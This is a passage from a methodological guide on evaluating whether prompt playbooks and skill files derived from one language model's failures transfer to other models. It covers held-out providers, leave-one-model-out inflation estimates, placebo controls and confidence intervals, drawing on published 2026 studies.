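| The source model, on new items | Advice that fits only particular tasks | Habits of that one model |
| Another size or version from the same provider | Advice that fits only that exact model | Habits common to the provider's models |
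| A model from another provider | Advice that fits only one provider's models | Weaknesses common to the current generation of models |
| A model from another provider, released after the freeze | Any influence of the target on the guide | Training data that includes the published guide or the benchmark |

A provider usually trains its models on similar data with similar methods, and may train the small ones on the outputs of the large ones. The models can therefore share tendencies, and a guide that corrects these in one model will seem to carry over when tested on another. *SkillOpt* (2026) reports four "genuine cross-model transfers" of skills optimized on GPT-5.4. The skills added 9.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.0 for GPT-5.4-nano on spreadsheet tasks, and 4.5 and 5.6 on mathematics. *SKILLADAM* also tests transfer between two OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini. These results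 are useful to an OpenAI customer who wants to switch to a cheaper model, but they don't show whether the skills would help Claude or Gemini.

The order describes the strength of the evidence, not how gains will change with distance. In the largest published study, gains did not shrink as distance increased.

### What breaks the test

If a held-out model does badly and the team reads its transcripts to fix the guide, that model becomes a source model, and its next score belongs with the seen models in the table. The same is true if the team only uses held-out scores to choose between two drafts. A team that expects to revise the guide should keep another provider in reserve for the final test.

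A model from the held-out provider may also have written the guide. It might phrase advice in a way that the provider's other models follow especially well, or include reminders that it needs itself. Lesort and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash propose prompt rewrites for targets that included Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The overlap doesn't seem to have mattered much, since Flash Lite had no significant gain from any other model's prompt. Faisal and colleagues avoided the problem by having OpenAI models write advice for Qwen and Gemma models. But their average transfer gain of 1.3 points combines eight pairings between the two providers with four inside one of them, so it doesn't measure transfer to a held-out provider alone.

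A model that grades answers may also give higher scores to answers in a style like its own, which would make a guide that pushes answers towards that style look better than it is. Scoring answers with a fixed program avoids this bias.

Harness defaults can also favour the source model. The chess harness gives each model a list of legal moves, yet it marked 9.0% of Muse Spark's moves as illegal. Lesort and colleagues suggest that bad formatting may cause some of these errors. If a team built its harness around a source model that never made this mistake, a guide that mentions the format could produce a large gain on the target model, but a better answer parser would produce the same gain without any guide. Before the test, someone who isn't writing the guide could check on a few development items that the harness can parse every target model's answers.

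Models from different companies may not be fully independent. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models that it had trained on outputs from its own R1 model. A guide based on R1's failures might suit those models unusually well. Companies don't always disclose such training, so the best protection is to hold out several providers.

### The playbook-transfer study

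Lin and colleagues followed much of this procedure in a protocol they call "distill-validate-transfer". They ran a source model several times on each task and collected the tasks it always failed and those it sometimes failed. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 then condensed the records into a playbook of roughly 300 to 700 words. After checking the playbook on the source side, Lin and colleagues gave it unchanged to other models.

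One playbook, based on Qwen2.5-14B's failures in retail customer service, has eight rules. They include looking up the customer and the order before changing anything, making one tool call per turn, and retrying a failed call with corrected details instead of passing the customer to a human.

On the two main benchmarks, the source models were all Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The targets were Qwen2.5 models, the newer Qwen3 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Lin and colleagues call transfers to both Qwen3 and Llama "cross-family", but only Llama comes from a different provider.

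#### Household tasks

The first benchmark was ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation. The researchers tested four playbooks on two sets of games, one in rooms from the benchmark's training data and one in new rooms. This gave eight gains for each target at each temperature, each averaged over five runs.

| Target | Success with no playbook, temperature 0 (%) | Gains at temperature 0 (points) | Gains at temperature 0.3 (points) |
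|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 and 35.0 | −0.1 to +9.3 | −22.6 to +5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7 and 67.9 | +4.9 to +12.2 | −3.8 to +16.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0 and 45.5 | +11.2 to +23.6 | +9.5 to +23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.4 and 42.0 | +13.6 to +22.8 | +15.0 to +25.0 |

The Llama results are strong evidence that the playbooks' gains transfer to another provider's models. All 16 gains were at least 13.6 points, and the playbooks were written without using the test games, Meta's models, or any input from Meta.

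The playbooks helped mainly in games where the agent would otherwise have used up its 50 steps. In one game, Qwen2.5-32B had to heat an egg and put it on the countertop. Without a playbook, it opened drawers and cabinets until it ran out of steps and never went to the microwave. With a playbook that included the sequence for heating things and advice to search open surfaces first, it finished in 10 steps. Advice like this describes the simulated house, so it's not surprising that it also helped Llama.

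Whether a playbook helps can depend on the temperature setting. GPT-5.4 wrote the longest playbook from Qwen2.5-7B's failures. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), this playbook raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 6.9 points on the first set of games and 9.3 on the second. At temperature 0.3, which adds a little randomness, it lowered the scores by 16.0 and 7.3 points. On the first set, the share of games that ran out of steps rose from 58% to 80%. Without the playbook, the model's score on those games hardly changed with temperature.

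A guide can stop working on its own source model after a small change of settings, such as a higher temperature. At that temperature, the same playbook added 25.0 and 19.3 points for Llama. A team that had tested only one temperature could have concluded either that the playbook helps Qwen2.5-7B or that it doesn't, depending on the temperature.

Lin and colleagues also compared this playbook with five worked examples of about the same total length. Qwen3-32B solved 107 of 148 games with the playbook and 91 with the examples, a difference of 10.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 18.9). This is a harder test than comparison with a placebo, because the examples contain real information about the task.

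#### Customer service

The second benchmark was τ2-bench, which simulates customer service tasks in separate airline, retail and telecom domains. The researchers call each combination of playbook, target model and domain a route. There were 81 routes to Qwen2.5 models and 54 to Qwen3 and Llama models.

Testing 135 routes at the usual 5% threshold would produce about seven false positives even if no playbook had any effect. Holm correction reduces this risk by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and giving each its own threshold. The smallest must be below 0.05/135, the next below 0.05/134, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that result and all later ones count as not significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive among the 135 tests at 5% or less.

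The three smallest p-values, calculated back from the corrected figures, were about 0.00024, 0.00055 and 0.00070. The first is below its threshold of 0.00037 but the second is not below its own, so only one route remains significant. In that route, a telecom playbook from Qwen2.5-14B raised the telecom score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model in the same family, by 9.7 points. The other two routes lowered scores by 9.4 points on Qwen3-8B and 9.5 points on Qwen3-32B. All three results pass the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among accepted results.

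The playbooks may still have affected the 134 routes that failed the correction. The 95% intervals for single routes were often ten points wide or more, so the test could have missed a gain of 4 or 5 points. Averages over many routes are more informative. Calculated from the published figures, the average gain was about 2.2 points for the Qwen2.5 targets, almost exactly zero for the two Qwen3 targets and 1.5 for Llama. The Qwen3 results varied widely, though. All six playbooks lowered Qwen3-32B's retail score, by 4.7 to 9.5 points, and five of the six raised its telecom score.

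None of the 18 routes to Llama had a negative average, and the largest gain was 5.3 points. The playbooks therefore did better on another provider's model than on newer models from their own provider. This may be partly because Llama solved only 8% of the retail tasks without a playbook, so no playbook could have lowered its score there by more than 8 points.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether a playbook works better in the domain it came from. On the Qwen2.5 targets, playbooks added 3.34 points in their own domain and 1.62 in the other two, an advantage of 1.72 points (95% interval 0.25 to 2.97). The comparison uses the same file in every domain, so length and layout can't explain the difference. Of the 19,683 ways to assign one "own" domain to each of the nine playbooks, 3.5% gave an advantage at least this large (p = 0.035).

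This result doesn't hold for the other target models. In the published figures for Qwen3 and Llama, the playbooks raised scores by an average of 0.1 points in their own domain and 0.7 points in other domains.

The researchers also tested a placebo on three routes where the playbook had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote each playbook as generic workflow advice, keeping its length, sections and checklist style but removing the tool names and domain procedures.

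| Playbook's source | Target | No playbook (%) | Placebo (%) | Playbook (%) | Playbook minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, retail | Qwen2.5-14B, retail | 55.2 | 57.1 | 62.6 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, telecom | Qwen2.5-7B, airline | 15.6 | 14.4 | 8.7 | −5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline | Qwen3-32B, retail | 72.4 | 70.7 | 60.8 | −9.9 |

The placebo stayed within two points of the unaided score each time, so both the benefit and the harm came mostly from the playbooks' content. In one airline task, for example, a customer asked about a booking and then complained about a delay. The telecom playbook often led Qwen2.5-7B to send the customer a compensation certificate, which was wrong in that task, and its success rate fell from 62% to 12%.

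Three hand-picked routes are weak evidence, though, and none tested a model from another provider. The first isn't a transfer, because Qwen2.5-14B was both source and target. Nobody has run a placebo on Llama, so it's unknown how much of its gains came from the advice itself.

#### A change of context length

The third benchmark, XBench-DeepSearch, consists of questions that an agent answers by searching the web. The playbook came from the failures of Tongyi-DeepResearch, another Alibaba model, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens. The playbook included advice on search budgets and when to stop.

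With the same limit, the playbook raised Qwen3-32B's tool calls by 12%. When Lin and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, the playbook increased tool calls from 10.4 to 24.7 per question. The share of runs that repeated an identical search rose from 17% to 39%, and the share that answered within ten tool calls fell from 78% to 30%. Accuracy rose only from 45.3% to 46.7%, so an evaluation that reported accuracy alone would not have shown these changes.

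In a small pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, a held-out provider, the researchers decided in advance to raise an alert if a playbook added more than 5 tool calls per question. It added 4.86, so there was no alert, even though this was a 347% increase over the roughly 1.4 calls Gemini made without the playbook. Setting a threshold in advance prevents researchers from changing it later, but the threshold can still be poorly chosen.

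### Other published tests

Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026), in *APO-DD*, ran a test close to the full procedure. The task was to sort the messages in a busy chat channel into separate conversations. They started from 150 messages that Qwen3.5-9B had sorted wrongly and used another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash, to propose changes to the prompt. They then ran the finished prompts on 5,000 unseen messages with Qwen3.5-9B and with Google's Gemma-4-12B, which had played no part in the optimization.

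Takada and colleagues optimized the task instructions and the chat format separately, under four ways of assigning messages to conversations. On Qwen3.5-9B, the new format beat the starting prompt in all four cases, while the new instructions did not always help. On Gemma, the new instructions beat the starting prompt in three cases (in the fourth, the optimizer had found no improvement and returned the original), but the new formats did worse than the starting prompt in most cases. Someone choosing what to transfer based on Qwen's scores would have picked the formats. The researchers ran each optimization only once and tested only one outside model, so another run might have given a different pattern.

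*HarnessCompass* (2026) tests an automatically improved harness, which includes more than written advice. The researchers developed it with GPT-5.4, then froze it and ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's score rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tasks used in development and from 70.2% to 73.6% on the others. The development tasks were only about a tenth of the total, so their larger gain could be noise, or the harness could have contained details of those tasks.

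That possibility is a good reason to test on unseen items even when the provider is new. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), automatically improved harnesses raised scores on 34 unseen tasks by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, left them unchanged for GPT-5.4, and lowered them by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

The largest reported gains on other providers' models come from tests that reused the items from development. In *CoEvoSkills*, Claude Opus 4.6 developed skill files separately for each of 85 tasks, using up to five pass-or-fail results from the hidden tests. The other models then attempted the same tasks. The table compares the tests on outside providers' models.

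| Test | Source | Held-out target | Unseen items | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, ALFWorld at temperature 0 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | +13.6 to +22.8 |
| Lin and colleagues, τ2-bench | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 0 to +5.3 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | +3.4 |
| *CoEvoSkills* | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large 3 | No | +35.4 to +42.4 |
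| *SkillRevise* | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-2.6, Qwen-3.6-Plus | No | +5.3 to +29.8 |

The same skill files in *CoEvoSkills* added 43.1 and 44.1 points for two other Anthropic models, slightly more than for any model from another provider. This might mean the files are fitted to Anthropic's models, but the lead over Qwen3 Coder, which gained 42.4 points, is small. One of the two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also ran in a harness that none of the other providers' models used.

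*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) tested transfer in both directions by moving skills between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, models from two Chinese companies. The transferred skills raised scores in 11 of 12 combinations of target model and benchmark, by 4.2 points on average.

### Interpreting a pass or a failure

If the held-out models gain more from the guide than from the placebo, some of its benefit carries over to them on similar tasks with the same settings. Two or three providers are too few to support a claim about models in general, and an uncertainty interval that accounts for the choice of models will be much wider than one that accounts only for the choice of tasks. The source model may still gain more from the guide than the held-out models do, in which case using the guide to compare them would favour the source model.

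A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. The advice may suit only the source model, which is a missing own-model advantage in the additive model, or the target may not respond to any advice, which is low responsiveness. Testing a single guide can't distinguish the two. GPT-5.6 Luna may be an unresponsive target, since no optimizer improved it in the chess study.

When a guide fails to help a new model, the best follow-up is to write another from that model's own failures, with the same method and effort, and test it on the same unseen items. If the new guide helps, the first was a poor fit or just a worse guide. Lin and colleagues did this for Qwen3-32B on the web-search questions with the longer context. Accuracy was 46.0% with the playbook from its own failures, 46.7% with the transferred one and 45.3% with none. The playbook from its own failures also raised the number of tool calls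 more than the transferred one did, to 36.1 per question. So a poor fit between models can't be the main reason the transferred playbook failed to improve accuracy there. Either Qwen3-32B gains little from such advice on these questions, or this way of writing playbooks doesn't work for them.

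## Leave-one-model-out comparisons

When a team holds out one provider, that provider's models contribute nothing to the guide, and the result depends on which provider the team chose. A leave-one-model-out comparison avoids both problems by holding out each model in turn. The idea comes from cross-validation, in which statisticians fit a formula several times, each time leaving out one part of the data and testing the formula on that part.

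### One guide per target

The team needs every model's failures on the development items, a set of unseen test items, and a writing procedure that it fixes in advance. The procedure says how many transcripts the writer gets, how long the guide may be and how many drafts to write. For each target model $t$, the team then does the following:

1. Gather the failures of all the other models, without any of $t$'s.
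2. Write a guide from them by the fixed procedure, using only the other models' scores to choose between drafts.
3. Freeze the guide.
4. Run $t$ on the test items with no guide and with this leave-one-out guide.
5. Run $t$ on the same items with a pooled guide, written by the same procedure from the failures of all the models, including $t$.

Call the leave-one-out guide $g_{-t}$ and the pooled guide $g_{all}$. The inflation for target $t$ is the difference between its two gains:

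$$I(t) = \text{gain}(t, g_{all}) - \text{gain}(t, g_{-t}) = S(t, g_{all}) - S(t, g_{-t}).$$

Both gains are measured from the same score without a guide, so that score cancels out of the inflation. A lucky or unlucky run without the guide changes both gains but not the inflation.

The pooled guide and the leave-one-out guide should be based on the same number of transcripts. If the pooled guide uses 30 failures from each of three models, the leave-one-out guide should use 45 from each of the remaining two, so that both have 90. Otherwise the pooled guide would have 50% more material, which might make it better for any model. If one model has only 35 failures, the team can lower the total for both guides. Both should also have the same length limit.

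### A worked example

In this invented example, a team compares three models, A, B and C. The scores are percentages of unseen tasks solved.

| Model | No guide | Pooled guide | Leave-one-out guide | Pooled gain | Leave-one-out gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 62 | 58 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 55 | 63 | 61 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 65 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Mean** | **55** | **63.7** | **61.3** | **8.7** | **6.3** | **2.3** |

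The pooled guide adds 8.7 points on average, but 2.3 of those (about 27%) depended on the writer having seen the target model's own failures. The other 6.3 points are a better estimate of how much the guide would help a fourth, similar model.

The team would still publish the pooled guide, since the three leave-one-out guides exist only to test the writing procedure. The pooled guide would give a fourth model advice based on three models instead of two, so 6.3 points may be slightly too low. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the same logic to check a formula that estimates a model's size from its accuracy on factual questions. For each of 93 open models, the researchers refitted the formula to the other 92 and predicted the size of the missing one. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48.

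The 27% applies to a pool of three models, in which A's failures make up a third of the transcripts. In a pool of ten, they would make up a tenth and the inflation would probably shrink, but a guide written entirely from A's failures could still fit A just as closely. Low inflation in a large pool therefore doesn't rule out a large own-model advantage, and the figure means little unless the team also reports the pool size.

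In the example, the pooled guide still draws on three models and each leave-one-out guide on two, so the wider mix may improve the pooled guide for every model. To avoid this imbalance, the team can skip the pooled guide and run each leave-one-out guide on all three models. Each guide then draws on two models, and A's failures are included in the guides written without B and without C but not in the guide written without A. The inflation is the average score in cells where the target model contributed failures minus the average in cells where it didn't. As in a source-by-target table, differences in the guides' general quality and in how strongly the models respond cancel out. The estimate will probably be larger than with the pooled guide, because each contributing model now supplies half of the transcripts instead of a third.

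### Leaving out a provider's whole family

If the pool contains a smaller model from A's provider, leaving out only A may not remove A's habits from the guide. Suppose A scores 61 with a guide developed without A, and 58 with one developed without either model. Compared with the pooled score of 62, these scores suggest an inflation of 1 point and 4 points, respectively.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measured a similar effect in a benchmark that tests whether models notice grammatical errors in 30 languages. Linguists wrote the sentences, and a sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two of five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. Selecting sentences this way lowers those five models' scores. To find out how far the effect spread, Burkert and colleagues rescored all models on the sentences that had qualified without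 relying on a given provider's model.

Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the other models, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and the best model reached only 0.36. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 had also lost points because of Grok 4.1 Fast's vote, although the linguists never consulted either of them. A comparison that left out only Grok 4.1 Fast would have wrongly counted the other two Grok models as unseen.

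This evidence comes from test questions, where including a family's failures lowers its scores. Including them in a guide should raise its scores, but nobody has measured by how much. The effect also varied between providers, with Google's models gaining only 0.02 and OpenAI's losing 0.01. In the meeting-assistant experiments by Khairy and colleagues, failures recurred about as often on other providers' models as on models from the same provider. A team can't tell in advance whether a provider's models will share failures, so leaving out the whole provider is safer. It also reduces the number of leave-one-out guides needed for twelve models from four providers from twelve to four. A model trained on the outputs of another provider's model belongs in that provider's group as well.

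Researchers in other areas have left out whole groups for the same reason. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used examples from 18 datasets to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The study measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one.

| Test of the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B | AUC |
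|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation, with every dataset in both training and test | 0.996 |
| Separate test sets from the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Each dataset left out of training in turn | 0.912 |

Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the answer right by recognizing the dataset. Testing on new prompts from the same datasets didn't reveal this, just as testing on hidden tasks doesn't reveal that a guide is overfitted to one model. Scores from ordinary cross-validation and from testing on left-out datasets differed by 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models.

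Fomin also checked which features lost their weight in the classifier when a dataset was left out. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features depended on particular datasets in this way. A team could similarly check which lines disappear from its guide when one model's failures are left out. If the line "Do not stop after describing a plan" disappears whenever A's failures are missing, it is probably based only on A. The team would have to compare several drafts, because a line can also disappear by chance.

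Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, predicted models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from their scores on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one laboratory's models at a time. The predictions missed by an average of 6.5 points for OpenAI's models, 7.3 for Google's, 10.6 for DeepSeek's and 12.4 for Anthropic's. The average across the four laboratories was 9.2 points, but holding out only OpenAI would have given a figure about 3 points lower, and holding out only Anthropic one about 3 points higher.

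### Writers who have already seen the failures

A person who has read model A's transcripts can't forget them when writing the guide that is supposed to leave A out. They may add a warning about stopping early because they remember A doing it, then justify it with one example from model B's transcripts. This makes the guides written with and without A's transcripts more alike, so the inflation looks smaller than it is.

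One person can still write both guides for target A. They first read the failures of B and C, write the guide without A, and hand it over. Only then do they read A's failures and write the pooled guide. They have now read all three models' failures, so someone else has to write the guide without B, and a team testing three models needs three writers. Each target should have its own pooled guide, written by the person who wrote its leave-one-out guide, so that differences in skill between writers mostly cancel. The pooled guide may still be better because its writer has had more practice.

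A language model is more convenient because each guide can come from a fresh session with no memory of the others. The team has to make sure that the session contains only the permitted transcripts. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models improve harnesses, keeps its test data out of the environment where the model works, so it doesn't rely on the model obeying an instruction not to look. Storing the target's transcripts where the writing model can't open them provides the same protection here.

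Information about A can also leak through the procedure. If the team sorts all the models' failures into types before writing any guides, the writer can learn about A from a label such as "stops after describing a plan", even without seeing A's transcripts. The team has to redo the sorting for each guide, without the held-out model's failures. The same problem arises if the team refined the writing model's prompt while reading A's failures, and it is harder to fix.

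### Variation between guides written from the same material

Two guides written by the same procedure from the same failures can differ greatly. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write their own playbooks while working through training tasks. In one experiment, Qwen3.8-27B learned to operate apps by writing code. It went through the same training tasks three times in different orders and wrote a new playbook each time. The table shows its scores on separate evaluation tasks.

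| Playbook | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4 |
| First run | 82.5 |
| Second run | 58.9 |
| Third run | 30.0 |

Retesting a playbook changed its score by at most 5.0 points in these experiments, so most of the difference came from the playbooks themselves. Pham and colleagues tested eleven combinations of model, benchmark and type of feedback with this system. In six, at least one of the three playbooks was clearly harmful, and in three of those six, another run of the same procedure produced one that was not. Results from a second playbook system varied similarly. With Qwen3.5-9B on a shopping benchmark, one of its playbooks raised the score by 13.2 points and another lowered it by 14.0.

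A procedure that reads all the failures at once may be steadier than one that adds lessons as it goes, where the order of the tasks matters. But even modest variation can swamp an inflation of 2 or 3 points. Suppose that guides written the same way differ in quality with a standard deviation of $s$ points, and that the team writes $k$ guides of each kind. For one target, this variation alone gives the inflation a standard error of

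$$s\sqrt{2/k}.$$

If $s$ is 3 points, the standard error is 4.2 points with one guide of each kind and 1.9 with five. Adding targets has limited benefit because they all use the same pooled guide. If the pooled guide in the worked example happened to be 2 points better than usual for every model, the true average inflation would be 0.3 points instead of 2.3.

The remedy is to write several guides of each kind and average their scores. Reporting only the best guide's score would bring back the winner's curse. A team that plans to publish the best of five drafts can include that selection in the fixed procedure, but it must then select each leave-one-out guide without using the target model's scores.

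A team testing ten models, with five leave-one-out guides for each model and five pooled guides, needs 55 guides. With 200 test items, it needs 2,000 task runs without a guide, 10,000 with pooled guides and 10,000 with leave-one-out guides. It can reuse the failure transcripts for every guide, so collecting them costs no more than for a single pooled guide. A team with less money could leave out providers instead of models, or leave out only a few of the models in turn.

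### The nearest published tests

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used leave-one-model-out comparisons on prompts or improvement guides, possibly because of the cost. Ye and colleagues suggested optimizing a prompt on several models at once so that people could use it directly with a new model, such as GPT-5, when it came out. A leave-one-model-out comparison would be the natural way to test this.

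The chess study by Lesort and colleagues comes closest to a leave-one-model-out comparison. Each of its seven models served as both source and target, but each prompt came from only one model. *HarnessOpt-Bench* ran improved harnesses on two unseen models, and the harnesses kept only part of their gain. It did not rotate which models were held out, so the harnesses may have fit the unseen models poorly, or those models may simply benefit less from improved harnesses.

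In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared skill files transferred from another model with files made for the target model. Their method checks which instructions an agent followed before revising its skill file. They took 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its first skill files, revised the files with GPT-5.5, and gave the revised files to two other models without further changes. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 of the tasks with the transferred files and 26 with files revised on its own runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 with the transferred files and 22 with files revised on its own runs.

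The differences of nine and four tasks look like inflation, but as in *SkillRevise*, the models' own files came from repeated tries at the tasks being scored, so luck may have raised their scores. Tan and colleagues checked for this by running the final files three more times with GPT-5.5. Their method originally solved 24 of the 52 tasks, and the reruns averaged 22.0. The *SkillRevise* method originally solved 17 of the same tasks, but its reruns averaged only 7.3, barely above the 7.0 for unrevised files. A leave-one-model-out comparison avoids this problem because the target model is run on the test items for the first time with every guide.

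### Models as the sample

A claim that a guide helps language models in general is a claim about models, so the sample size is the number of models tested, no matter how many test items each one is given.

In *SkillRevise*, transferred skill files added 29.8 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 5.3 for Kimi-2.6 and 8.8 for Qwen-3.6-Plus on 57 tasks, a mean of 16.7 points. An estimate for only these four models on similar tasks can treat each task run as an observation, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 25 points, so the files clearly helped these models on average.

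For a claim about models in general, there are only four observations. The usual interval for the mean of $n$ values with standard deviation $s$ is

$$\bar{D} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is 16.7 and $s$ is 11.6. Four models give three degrees of freedom, so the multiplier $t$ is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval runs from −1.8 to 35.1 points. It includes zero even though all four gains are positive, because four values give only a rough estimate of how widely gains vary. The formula also assumes that gains follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with four models. A simpler test that counts only the signs is also inconclusive, since four gains would all have the same sign one time in eight if each were equally likely to be positive or negative.

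Adding models would help much more than adding tasks. Some of the spread between the four gains is noise from having only 57 tasks, which more tasks would reduce, but the rest is real variation between models. The table gives ranges because the amount of noise depends on both how many tasks the files fixed and how many they made each model fail.

| Test | Approximate margin on either side of the mean (points) |
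|---|---|
| 4 models, 57 tasks (the actual test) | 18 |
| 4 models, 171 tasks | 15 to 17 |
| 4 models, unlimited tasks | 13 to 17 |
| 12 models, 57 tasks | 7 |

The second and fourth tests need the same number of runs. The last row assumes that the eight extra models would vary as much as the first four.

Predicting the files' effect on a fifth model requires an even wider interval, because a single model can be far from the average. The margin becomes $t_{n-1}\,s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, and the interval runs from about −25 to 58 points. This range gives almost no information, so the practical option is to test the fifth model.

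In the worked example, the same calculation gives the inflations of 4, 2 and 1 points a mean of 2.3 and a 95% interval from −1.5 to 6.1. The interval includes zero, so three models aren't enough to show that the pooled guide would have any inflation for models in general. The figure of 27% is even less certain.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the models are drawn independently and at random from all the models of interest. Researchers choose models they can afford and access, and usually prefer well-known recent ones. An interval based on such a group is weak evidence about small, old or specialized models, however many models the group contains.

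Models also resemble one another. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's benchmark score from a few of its answers and the full results of other models. By default, it uses only models whose past results resemble the target model's, and it gives no estimate if there are fewer than three. Using all of the models would assume that they come from the same distribution, and Huang and colleagues warn that an unusual target breaks this assumption and makes the estimates worse.

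Suppose that a team tests twelve models, three from each of four providers, and that the gains of models from the same provider have a correlation of 0.5. The twelve models are then worth about

$$\frac{12}{1 + (3-1) \times 0.5} = 6$$

independent ones. If the same twelve came from only two providers, the divisor would be 3.5 and they would be worth between three and four. A simple precaution is to average the gains within each provider first and then calculate the interval from the provider averages, which in the first case leaves four values.

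Leave-one-out guides also depend on one another. With ten models in the pool, any two guides share eight of their nine source models. If those eight happen to have failures that produce unusually good advice, all ten targets will do well together, and the spread between their gains won't show that the whole set was lucky. Repeating the comparison with a different pool of models would detect this, but it requires another full set of guides.

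## What makes a guide carry over

Some guides help every model researchers try them on, while others more than halve another model's score. The experiments differ in many ways, so none isolates a single cause. Comparing them still shows what tends to accompany successful transfer, and the writer controls much of it.

### Procedures for the task

In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) built skill files for spreadsheet work with two Alibaba models, Qwen3.5-35B and the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The same model attempts 200 spreadsheet problems and writes the skill file from its runs. It studies each run separately and proposes a change to the file. For a failed run, it can open the files involved and test a fix, and it drops failures that it can't explain. It then merges the proposals in several rounds, under instructions to keep changes that recur across runs and discard one-off fixes.

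A skill the 35B model wrote this way raised the 122B model's score on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, by 57.65 points, the highest of six results for the same two models on that benchmark. The last column shows how each skill changed the 122B model's score on the full SpreadsheetBench, which contains the kind of task the skills were written for.

| Starting skill | Runs used | WikiTableQuestions, starting skill | WikiTableQuestions, new skill | Change | Change on SpreadsheetBench |
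|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spreadsheet skill | Failures | 74.68 | 68.32 | −6.36 | +8.50 |
| Anthropic's spreadsheet skill | Successes | 74.68 | 76.14 | +1.46 | +2.73 |
| Anthropic's spreadsheet skill | Both | 74.68 | 77.33 | +2.65 | +3.87 |
| Draft written without any runs | Failures | 23.73 | 81.38 | +57.65 | −7.70 |
| Draft written without any runs | Successes | 23.73 | 32.82 | +9.09 | −4.57 |
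| Draft written without any runs | Both | 23.73 | 54.55 | +30.82 | −5.83 |

The average change on WikiTableQuestions is 15.9 points, but the median is about 6. Ni and colleagues measured each change from the starting skill, and the largest gain started from a draft that hardly improved on the 21.50 the 122B model scored with no skill. Anthropic's hand-written skill had already raised that model's score to 74.68, only 6.7 points below the best result in the table.

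With a general spreadsheet manual, the model's score rose from 21.50 to 74.68, which suggests that it could read tables well enough but often mishandled the files. Advice on handling files describes the task, so it has a good chance of helping another model.

Even a sound procedure may not suit every model. On 200 held-out spreadsheet problems, Anthropic's skill raised the 122B model's score from 27.67 to 48.33 but lowered the 35B model's from 19.00 to 9.67. After the 35B model revised the skill using its failures and successes, its score rose to 29.67. The 122B model also did better with the revised version, scoring 55.00, so the additions that one model needs don't have to harm another.

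Each model used both its own skills and the other model's. On the held-out problems, the published gains were on average 2.3 points larger when a model used its own skills, though this difference ranged from −4.4 to 8.5 points across the six combinations of starting skill and runs. Which model wrote the skill mattered more, as skills by the 122B model added 17.8 points on average and skills by the 35B model added 8.6.

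These models belong to one family, which makes transfer easier. Ni and colleagues also gave some of the Qwen skills to Google's Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both models improved on spreadsheet tasks.

The transfers in *SkillOpt* also stay within one family. The next table compares skills optimized for each target with skills optimized for GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark | Target | No skill | Target's own skill | GPT-5.4's skill | Retained share |
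|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 0.82 |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 42.5 | 26.5 | 0.16 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 32.8 | 19.2 | 0.25 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 1.40 |

*SkillOpt* highlights that GPT-5.4-mini retained 82% of the gain on spreadsheets. Across all four rows, transferred skills added 22.5 points, while the target models' own skills added 52.5, so the models retained about 43% of the gain.

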